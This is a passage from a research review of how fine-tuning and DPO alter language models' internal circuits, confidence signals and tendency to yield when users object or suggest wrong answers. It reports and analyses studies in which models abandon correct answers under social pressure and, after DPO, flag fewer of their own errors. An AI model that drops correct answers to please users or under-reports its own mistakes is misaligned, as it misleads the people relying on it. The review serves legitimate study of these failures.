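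The Goat-7B circuit scored 0.77 in Llama-7B (the table's first row), higher than Llama-7B's own circuit, even though Llama-7B had no arithmetic fine-tuning. Many of the heads that seemed new could therefore already help with the task in the base model. The circuit also outscored the full Llama-7B, perhaps because the ablation also disabled heads that worked against the correct answer, as Prakash and colleagues suggest. A head can join a circuit after training without being a new mechanism, either because its contribution grew or because the search admitted more heads. A comparison of yielding circuits before and after preference training should use the same search settings for both checkpoints and test the larger circuit in the earlier one.

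To find out why the arithmetic models did better, the researchers copied activations from Goat-7B into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to Goat-7B's accuracy, and copying the heads that transmit position also helped. FLoat-7B showed the same pattern. Llama-7B could use the improved signals immediately, so fine-tuning had kept them in a form that the base model's later layers could use. This positive result on the transfer test suggests that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism.

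Even when a circuit survives training, components outside it could account for much of the model's performance. With its 68 object-fetching heads ablated, the full FLoat-7B model still answered 51% of questions correctly, while its circuit without those heads scored 8%. Similarly, a researcher might show that a confidence circuit survives preference training intact and still miss a compliance pathway elsewhere in the network.

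### Arithmetic and the connections between components

Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well, so fine-tuning may not have needed to build anything new. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and uses tasks that its base model, Pythia-1.4B, did badly. The model continued number sequences correctly only 15.7% of the time, and standard LoRA training raised this to as much as 92.7%. The other tasks included addition, multiplication and finding least common multiples.

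The researchers extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. They treated the network as a graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the connections between them. To score an edge, they compared the model's activations on a normal problem and an altered one, such as a subtraction in place of an addition:

$$\text{importance} \approx \left| (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{normal}})^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|$$

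Here $e$ is the activation passed along the edge, and $L$ is a loss measuring the effect on the output. The gradient $\nabla_{e_k} L$, averaged over $m = 5$ steps between the normal and altered values, estimates how sensitive the loss is to that activation. An edge scores highly if its activation differs a lot between the two problems and the output is sensitive to the difference. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges at each checkpoint.

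The circuits reproduced more than 70% of the models' performance throughout, including before fine-tuning. For the base model, that meant reproducing poor performance, since a faithful circuit explains what a model does even when its answers are wrong.

Wang and colleagues counted how many nodes or edges entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, and divided the average by the number in the original circuit. Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes in the three tasks they highlight. Edges also changed faster than nodes when the team updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and when they repeated the addition and subtraction task in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The changes slowed as accuracy improved, and the early layers changed least. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganising connections, whereas earlier work had emphasised added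 components.

Some of this gap between edges and nodes comes from how the method counts. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and training replaces 10 of them, the researchers would record 10 lost edges and 10 new ones, but no change in nodes, because the head is still there. The 5% cut-off also affects the count, because an edge ranked just below it can enter the circuit after a small rise in importance, even though the connection already existed.

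The edge changes do seem to carry useful information. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with giving them to five random layers. With the same number of trainable parameters, accuracy on number sequences was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with the random ones. The advantage was much smaller for multiplication and division, at 96.0% against 95.5%.

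We would expect stable nodes and changing edges if training reroutes an existing signal. But the result is also compatible with a shared change, because the method measures only whether a node stays important, not what it represents. A head that carried confidence in the answer "Canberra" before training and a mixture of confidence and deference afterwards would count as unchanged. Distinguishing the two explanations would require probing the same nodes for confidence at each checkpoint.

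### How DPO reduced toxic text

Preference training differs from these kinds of fine-tuning because its objective penalises drift from the starting model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO affected toxic text generation in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, which gave them a toxicity direction in the model's activations.

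They then searched the MLP layers for neurons that write along this direction. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function, not the logistic function from the DPO loss. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the stream. The researchers selected the 128 value vectors closest to the toxicity direction, many of which promoted swear words or insults. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting just one of these vectors from the final layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

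For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations. In each pair, the preferred one was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected one was steered towards toxicity. No human labellers chose between them. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights that the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. But the activation $m_i$ of the toxic neurons fell, because DPO had shifted the residual stream so that it matched the neurons' key vectors less well. The neurons therefore added less to the stream.

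The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 usually have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of their contributions. Suppose a value vector moves by −0.02 along the direction of the shift, and its neuron has an activation of −0.1. The neuron then contributes +0.002 to the shift. That is negligible alone, but a thousand such neurons would contribute 2.

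Lee and colleagues call the total shift an offset and argue that the model uses it to bypass the toxic neurons. They tested whether these neurons still worked by making them easier to activate in the trained model, and toxicity returned to about its original level.

They also suggest why this offset is diffuse while the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found is localised. DPO's penalty on drift may favour many small changes, while ordinary fine-tuning can make large changes in a few places. This is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in their models, tasks and data, and Lee and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty.

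### The dispute over toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO makes tiny changes throughout the network, but dispute that it works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in the pre-DPO version of each model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If lowering these activations were the main mechanism, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did with DPO.

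| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16% in Mistral-7B and only 2 to 3% in the other two models. These shares could be somewhat too low, since averaging activations hides neurons that fire strongly on a few prompts, but they are still far below the full effect.

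The result is consistent with the experiment in which Lee and colleagues brought toxicity back. Their experiment showed that toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when activated strongly enough, but it did not show that quieting them accounted for most of the original reduction.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction fell. Because the value vectors hardly changed, this is approximately

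$$\Delta_i \approx (m_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}})\,(v_i \cdot \hat{w})$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the toxicity direction, scaled to length 1. A neuron can reduce toxicity in two ways. If its value vector points towards toxicity, its activation must fall, and if its value vector points away, its activation must rise. The researchers split each kind again by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gave four groups. Patching all four reduced toxicity by about as much as DPO did, or more.

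The evidence supports a very diffuse mechanism rather than four separate circuits. Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52 to 58% of the MLP neurons in each model. The contributions of the remaining neurons rose and partly cancelled the effect. The patch left those neurons out, which probably explains why it beat DPO in two of the models.

In a further experiment without any DPO training, the researchers raised or lowered the activations of 55% of neurons by only 1% each, whichever reduced toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the outputs scored somewhat worse on a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text. The whole analysis depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could count as toxic along one and anti-toxic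 along another.

If preference training changes yielding in the same diffuse way, ablating heads or neurons one at a time could easily miss the change. It would be better to run the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the same prompts and measure the average difference between their residual streams. If adding that difference to the SFT checkpoint made the model yield more, we could then check whether it also lowered the confidence signal, as it should if the same change affects both.

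However, the analogy is imperfect because these experiments used clean contrasts between toxic and harmless text to suppress something the base model already did, while human preference data reward truthfulness as well as agreement. Training on preference data may therefore produce less uniform changes.

### Why subtracting the base model does not reveal a circuit

Since the changes can be so diffuse, it is tempting to skip the search for components and simply subtract the base model from the fine-tuned one. This is the split that Nuti and colleagues use in TuCo, where each layer's output is a base part plus a fine-tuning part. They add up each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, and define the tuning contribution as

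$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \text{sum of fine-tuning parts} \rVert}{\lVert \text{sum of base parts} \rVert + \lVert \text{sum of fine-tuning parts} \rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the size of a vector. The value runs from 0 to 1. In most of the nine models they tested, it was clearly higher for chat conversations than for ordinary web text, as one would hope for a measure of fine-tuning's influence.

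Nuti and colleagues motivate the split with an idealised case in which fine-tuning keeps all the old circuits and adds new ones. The fine-tuning part is then exactly the sum of the new circuits' outputs. They cite Jain and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues for this case, although both studies mainly found models reusing old mechanisms. To extend the split to every fine-tuned model, they replace "circuit" with something much broader, a function that takes the stream's state at a layer and returns something to add to it. The difference between two layers always fits this definition, whether or not training added any circuits.

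Suppose a layer of the base model writes 2 units along the direction for confidence in Canberra, and preference training weakens this to 1. Subtracting the base model's output from the tuned model's gives a fine-tuning part of −1. No component in the network writes this −1, though it looks like the output of a new circuit that opposes the correct answer. The same layer just writes less, as the shared-change account predicts. Setting the fine-tuning part to zero would restore the full 2 units, so restoring confidence this way would not show that a separate circuit had existed.

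The base part also differs from what the base model would have computed on the same prompt. At each layer, Nuti and colleagues apply the base model's weights to the fine-tuned model's residual stream, which already includes the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers. If fine-tuning lowered confidence in layer 5, the base part at layer 10 could show low confidence too, even if layer 10's weights had not changed.

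Scaling the fine-tuning part up or down changes behaviour, but not selectively. Nuti and colleagues varied its size between 75% and 125% and chose the best setting for each task. This could reduce models' agreement with personal and political statements by an average of 2.8 to 25.2%, depending on the model. It also improved accuracy on 71% of the subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The fine-tuning part therefore contains everything that post-training changed, including knowledge, style and any tendency to yield.

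## How models encode confidence, and what preference training does to it

Determining whether preference training changes the circuits that carry confidence requires first identifying those circuits. Researchers have found several candidates. Some neurons in the last layer adjust how spread out the output probabilities are. Activations just before the answer influence whether the model answers, and activations just after it influence the confidence the model states. Preference training could change any one of these without changing the others.

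### Neurons that flatten or sharpen the output

A model's last step turns the residual stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The model first normalises the stream by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives the stream about the same length every time. It then compares the result with a stored vector for each token, and a better match produces a higher logit. These stored vectors form a matrix called the unembedding.

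*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the final MLP layer that work through this normalisation. They are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Each one writes a large vector into the stream, but in a direction that hardly affects any logit directly.

Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5, so normalisation divides by 5 instead of 3, and every difference between logits shrinks by 40%. If Canberra led Sydney by 2 logits, it now leads by 1.2. Canberra is still the top answer, but its probability when only the two cities are compared falls from 88% to 77%.

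To find such neurons, researchers look for large output vectors that affect all tokens almost equally. If $w$ is the neuron's output vector and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, then

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

LogitVar is the variance, over the whole vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between the neuron's output and each token's vector. A neuron with a very low LogitVar raises or lowers all the logits by similar amounts. This has little direct effect on the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

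Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Small by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, with and without freezing the normalisation's divisor. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the replacement's effect on the model's predictions, and in some cases most of it. It made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later ablated the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which changed the entropy of the output far more than the prediction loss.

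An entropy neuron multiplies every lead by the same positive number, so it can't make a lead negative or, by itself, make "Sydney" the top answer. But it can change how large a push appears, which is another reason to measure pushes relative to the scale of the model's leads.

The last layer also contains token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. They shift the output towards or away from this frequency distribution, which models roughly reproduce when they are very uncertain. The shift can change the top answer. If "Sydney" is a more common token than "Canberra", moving towards the distribution favours "Sydney".

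### Sharper outputs from similar neurons

Preference training often concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applied RLHF to Pythia 2.8B, using a public reward model in place of human labels, and found that output entropy fell steadily. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested the Tülu 3 lineage on 22,267 questions and counted 63 confident errors in the base model, 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR.

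The training objective seems to matter as well as the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning worsened calibration.

The DPO loss suggests one reason. Suppose there are two possible answers to a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and A is right 80% of the time. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8, which is perfect calibration. If the same labels become preference pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when

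$$\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

where $m$ is the score of A minus the score of B. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 used in the Qwen3-4B experiment, $m$ is about 28, which multiplies the reference model's odds on A by roughly a trillion. Real training stops long before that point, but the loss keeps favouring more extreme probabilities until it gets there.

Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons could explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. In each model's last MLP layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output vectors, then selected the ten of these with the lowest LogitVar.

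| Models compared | Entropy neurons in common, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and SFT | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, base and SFT | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, base and instruct | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B, base and instruct | 9 |

The neurons in both lists also had nearly the same balance of output size and LogitVar. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

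That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because it rests on a comparison of the neurons' output weights, not of how strongly the neurons fire. The comparison makes it unlikely that post-training replaced these neurons or redirected their output, but earlier layers could have changed their activations, as they did when DPO reduced toxic text. To test this, a researcher could set the entropy neurons in a chat model to their activations in the base model and measure how much of the change in confidence disappears.

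### Confidence and the decision to answer

Entropy neurons act at the very end of the computation, but a model may also use confidence earlier, to decide what to do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with an abstention task. The researchers gave models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. They rescaled these probabilities using separate questions, so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. Then they asked the same questions again and added abstaining as a fifth option.

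GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its first-round confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

To test cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction. They computed this direction from questions the model had answered correctly, taking the average difference between its activations when it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and when that preference was weak. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

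A model might abstain less because its confidence has risen or because it now requires less confidence to answer. The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the decision rule. This split is less informative than it looks because the supposed cause is almost the same quantity as the effect. They measured confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability, and Gemma abstained when the abstention option had the highest probability. The steering direction may also carry a general tendency to answer, since the researchers built it from the contrast between answering and abstaining.

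The activations just before Gemma's answer predicted stated and calibrated confidence largely independently, and contained more information than either measure. Adding one measure to the activations hardly improved the prediction of the other, so the researchers infer that both measures partly reflect a richer internal representation. But the activations predicted whether the answer was right only modestly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59.

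The distinction between confidence and the rule that uses it also applies to yielding. On the shared-change account, training alters the confidence, while on the rerouting account it alters the rule. The abstention study can't show which is right because it used only post-trained models. Their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and the researchers leave open whether RLHF or something else caused the models to use their confidence differently.

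### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model rates its own answer, it draws on a different part of the computation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gave Gemma 3 27B its own short answers to trivia questions and asked how confident it was in them. Steering, patching or ablating the activations at the line break just after the answer changed the rating. The same interventions at the position that produces the first word of the answer had no detectable effect.

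The researchers also swapped activations between questions. Gemma's stated confidence fell when they took the line-break activations from a question it was unsure about and inserted them after an answer it was sure of. By blocking attention between positions, they traced information from the answer to the line break at around layers 22 to 28, and from there to the rating at around layers 30 to 36. Each block changed only about a fifth of the ratings, so there are probably other routes.

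These results are good evidence against a single confidence circuit, but they also complicate studies of yielding. In a model of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break after "Canberra" are the same whether or not the user later objects. A probe there would detect intact confidence even if the shared-change account were true. Researchers therefore have to measure confidence after the objection, where the model is preparing its next answer.

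*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gives another reason to treat stated confidence and accuracy separately. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe directions for the two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Some of this separation may come from the prompts, since one probe used prompts that asked only for an answer and the other used prompts that asked only for a confidence rating. With a different method, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

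The same researchers tested whether the stated-confidence direction survives post-training by taking it from each base model and using it to steer the instruction-tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence was 88% without steering and ranged from 11% to 96% depending on the strength of steering, so the base model's direction continues to affect stated confidence after post-training. Post-training may still have moved the model's usual activations along that direction, which would raise stated confidence without changing the direction itself.

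### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand behind its answer. In these experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

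$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across eight models, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence. For calibrated answer probabilities, it was indistinguishable from zero.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold, confidence will predict commitment better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could account for. In four models that answered without a reasoning trace, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. This argument depends on answer probabilities capturing most of the information about correctness in stated confidence, which seems reasonable for these four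 models and less so for reasoning models.

Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split internally. Immediately after the answer, and before any mention of withholding it, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold it. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, and the two probe directions were almost at right angles. Kumaran also isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction that did not overlap with the answer-probability direction. Steering along that part towards low confidence made the model say "I don't know" more often.

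Readiness to commit is close to what studies of yielding need to measure. A model might have strong evidence for Canberra but little commitment to it. However, the models in these experiments could only withhold an answer, and nobody disagreed with them. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning might reward caution and style without tying confidence to correctness, but leaves the cause open.

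### The Value Axis

The most relevant experiment on preference training is in *The Value Axis*. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed.

Jiang and colleagues began with 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule such as "include a dash". The player learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and eventually works out the rule. The researchers ran Qwen on the first paragraph written after that discovery and subtracted its average activations before the successful step (in this example, the dash) from those after it. The average difference over all the conversations is the value axis. On 25 new rules, it distinguished text before the successful step from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

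The axis also tracked confidence in unrelated tasks. On competition maths problems, Qwen's activations were higher on the axis when it described its answer as correct, and fell just before it backtracked with a phrase such as "Wait". Steering the activations up the axis made Qwen more likely to predict that an unfinished solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. Steering them down had the opposite effects.

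Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a short list. On average, the models chose the preferred word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. To see whether the word's value had changed too, they placed each word on the list in the model's reply and measured the activations there. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards, and this share rose in 44 of the 50 models. They also trained ten models to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word scored lowest rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

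The preference also affected unrelated work. When the researchers asked 20 of the models to use the word each one preferred in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as Qwen did under upward steering. Control words did not have this effect, and avoided words led to longer programs with more comments.

This supports an important part of the shared-change account. DPO's loss has no term for confidence, yet DPO changed the model's position on an axis that affects both stated confidence and backtracking. Training on preference data that rewards conceding to users might similarly make a model more confident as it writes "You're right, it's Sydney".

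But the shift along the axis was much smaller than the change in behaviour. The models chose their preferred word 88% of the time, but it scored highest on the axis in only 36.2% of trials. When the researchers measured the words in the user's message instead of the reply, the rate at which the preferred word scored highest barely changed. Raising the word's value in the user's message didn't make the original model choose it more often either. The axis therefore seems to reflect confidence in a choice the model is already making, and DPO may have created the preference somewhere else. The effect is also not specific to preference training, because SFT on a mathematics or science benchmark raised the value of correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark.

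Jiang and colleagues did not test yielding to users, and it is hard to predict how the axis would affect it. A higher value makes Qwen persist with its current course, which could help it defend Canberra as its answer or equally help it continue a concession it had already started. A direct test would use DPO to reward concessions in one model and resistance in another, then measure the axis while each model conceded and while it defended its answer. It would also have to check confidence on questions where nobody objected, because the shared-change account predicts damage there too, not just a higher value for the words of a concession.

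### Fewer admitted errors after DPO

If DPO makes a model more confident in what it has just written, the model might also mark fewer of its own wrong answers as wrong. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) report this in *Forward versus Backward* for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. They trained one version to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct judgments of whether a proposed answer was right. Each model then solved new problems and labeled its own answers PASS or FAIL.

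| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 1.57 |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% | 1.14 |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% | 1.62 |

Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest three explanations for the drop in flagged errors. DPO may have made the outputs less varied and more confident, or the models may have generalised from seeing preferred responses marked as correct. A low sampling temperature, which makes outputs less random, may have amplified the effect. Temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the paper describes the same testing procedure for all the models.

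The false alarms suggest another possibility. Both trained models also flagged fewer right answers, as they would if they simply needed stronger evidence before saying FAIL. The last column of the table separates this from a loss of ability, using a standard formula from signal detection theory:

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(\text{share of wrong answers flagged}) - z(\text{share of right answers flagged})$$

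Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that the model's evidence of error is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. A model that only becomes more reluctant to say FAIL keeps the same sensitivity.

The model trained on verdicts fits that description because its sensitivity hardly changed, which would be consistent with rerouting. The model trained on solutions flagged about 21 of its 47 errors, compared with 40 of 59 before training. It seems to have lost some sensitivity, but the samples are too small to be sure. Its remaining errors may also have been harder to spot, because it solved more of the problems. Giving every model the same wrong solutions would remove that difference, and probing their activations would show whether the error signal itself had weakened.

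## Yielding measured at each training stage of open models

Unlike the experiments on confidence and DPO, some studies have tested how models respond to users' claims and objections. They compared successive checkpoints of the same model to find out which stage of training introduces yielding. The studies reached different answers, partly because they used different kinds of pressure and measured different things.

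### Thirteen checkpoints under the same pressure

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages. These included the base, SFT, DPO and released versions of OLMo-2 7B, and the SFT, DPO and released versions of Tülu-3 8B, whose base model is Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared the base and released versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets. Each checkpoint saw each question once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers calculated the lead and the push from the probabilities of the option letters just before the model answered. They counted a flip when the suggested option became the model's top answer. For the main results, they used only questions that the checkpoint answered correctly without the suggestion, and the sentence named the same wrong option for every checkpoint.

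A checkpoint with larger leads will flip less often under the same push, so the researchers sorted each checkpoint's questions into five equal groups by lead and plotted each group's flip rate against its median lead. If the median leads range from 0.5 to 4 in a base model and from 2 to 16 in its chat version, the fair comparison is between the groups with leads near 4, which are the largest leads in the base model but some of the smallest in the chat model.

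This control made a large difference because post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. OLMo-2's accuracy on MMLU, for example, was 56% as a base model and 57% after all its post-training. The push from a sentence placed before the question varied by a factor of two or three at most within a checkpoint, much less than the lead did. Post-trained models flipped less often than their base models in this setting, mainly because their leads were larger.

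### Base models already rank sources

Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how strongly, then chose ten comparisons between sentences. One tested whether a professor's statement moved the model more than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and another whether "I'm quite sure" moved it more than "might be". Across five pairs of base and released models and four datasets, there were 200 comparisons. In 196 of them, the sentence that moved the model more before post-training also did so after it.

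The count covers only the direction of each difference, and some of the comparisons are easy. Three of the ten test whether endorsing an option moves the model more than merely mentioning it ("One of the listed options is B"). The mention alone produced between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so much of what looks like deference in a single prompt may be a tendency to repeat a letter that the model has just read.

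Post-training did increase the size of the differences in some models. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion had an effect about one logit larger than a bare mention. This gap grew to between two and four logits in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed about the same in the models built on Llama-3.1.

So for claims in the prompt, post-training mostly adjusted an influence that the base model already had. We would expect this from rerouting, but a new component that amplified the old signal would also preserve the ranking, so the result is limited evidence against a separate pathway.

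### Objections after the model has answered

The results differed when the user spoke after the model had answered. In one version the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without naming another answer. The base versions of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their answers, abandoning almost none of their firmest and no more than 20% in any of the five groups except Qwen2.5's two loosest groups. The released models generally abandoned more than half of their loosest answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

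SFT checkpoints already abandoned answers after a bare objection. In Tülu-3, the SFT checkpoint did so more often than the later ones in every group, and preference training with DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO to the released model. But the conversational results leave out the OLMo-2 base model, so only Tülu-3 was measured before SFT, after SFT and after DPO.

These rates also include any answers that the model would have changed even after a neutral message. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between base and released models, but it could explain some of the changes among low-confidence answers.

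In the other version, the user replied by naming a wrong option, as in "I think the answer is B". This sentence flipped 61 to 100% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came as a reply, compared with 12 to 52% when it came before the question. A large lead gave little protection, even for the firmest answers.

| Model | Firmest fifth of answers flipped by a named alternative |
|---|---|
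| OLMo-2 SFT, DPO and released | All |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| Tülu-3 SFT, DPO and released | A third to three quarters |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About a quarter |
| Llama-3.1 base | About half |
| Mistral base | None |

Qwen2.5 Instruct is the exception among the released models. It dropped nearly all of its loosest answers but kept its firm ones more often than its base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't always make a model drop firm and loose answers alike.

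### Why a flat flip rate is ambiguous

Flip rates in OLMo-2, Mistral Instruct and Llama-3.1 Instruct hardly fall as the lead grows, and Yao and colleagues conclude from this that the models are complying with the user. But a flip rate doesn't measure the size of the push. In the earlier example with leads from 1 to 8, a constant push of 9 flipped all five answers, and so did an override that set every final lead to −1, so OLMo-2's result is consistent with either a constant push or an override.

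A constant push is also what Bayes' rule prescribes for a piece of evidence. For two competing answers, the rule says

$$\text{lead after} = \text{lead before} - \log \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{suggested answer is right})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{own answer is right})}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the starting lead. A push of 9 means treating the user's claim as about 8,100 times more likely if the suggested answer is right. That is far too much weight to give "I think the answer is B", so the yielding would still be unwarranted. But the model's confidence would count in full, and the model would keep an answer that started with a lead of 12.

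The constant push would have to be very large in some of these models. In the chat format, Mistral Instruct's typical leads were roughly 14 to 16 logits, yet it gave up nearly all of its firmest answers. The same sentence flipped far fewer answers when it came before the question, so a constant push would have to be much stronger in conversation. This makes something like an override more plausible but doesn't establish one.

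A flat line is more informative when it lies below 100%. If a model flips half of its answers at a lead of 2 and half at a lead of 8, its median push must be about 2 at the smaller lead and about 8 at the larger one. The push therefore grows with the lead, as it does under an override. The clearest case in the study is the base version of Llama-3.1, which flipped about half of its answers at every lead. Post-training can't have caused this pattern, because the base version hasn't had any.

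The flat lines may have another cause. The researchers sorted questions by the model's lead on the bare question, not by its lead just before the user objected, and writing an answer may make a model more or less committed to it. If the two leads are only loosely related, flip rates will look similar across the five groups even under a constant push.

The existing design could settle much of this because the user's reply names an option. The probabilities that show whether the answer flipped would also measure how strongly the reply pushed the model toward that option.

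### Instruction tuning mainly enlarges the lead

De Marez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about single prompts using many more models. They tested 56 models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one correct answer and one plausible false answer. They kept the questions on which the model favoured the correct answer, then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure.

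Eight kinds endorsed the false answer and flipped between 17% and 55% of answers, with an argument from an expert flipping the most. The other five gave only social context, such as saying that the user was a professor, and flipped fewer than 1%. In a single prompt, then, the model seems to change its answer only when the prompt endorses a false one.

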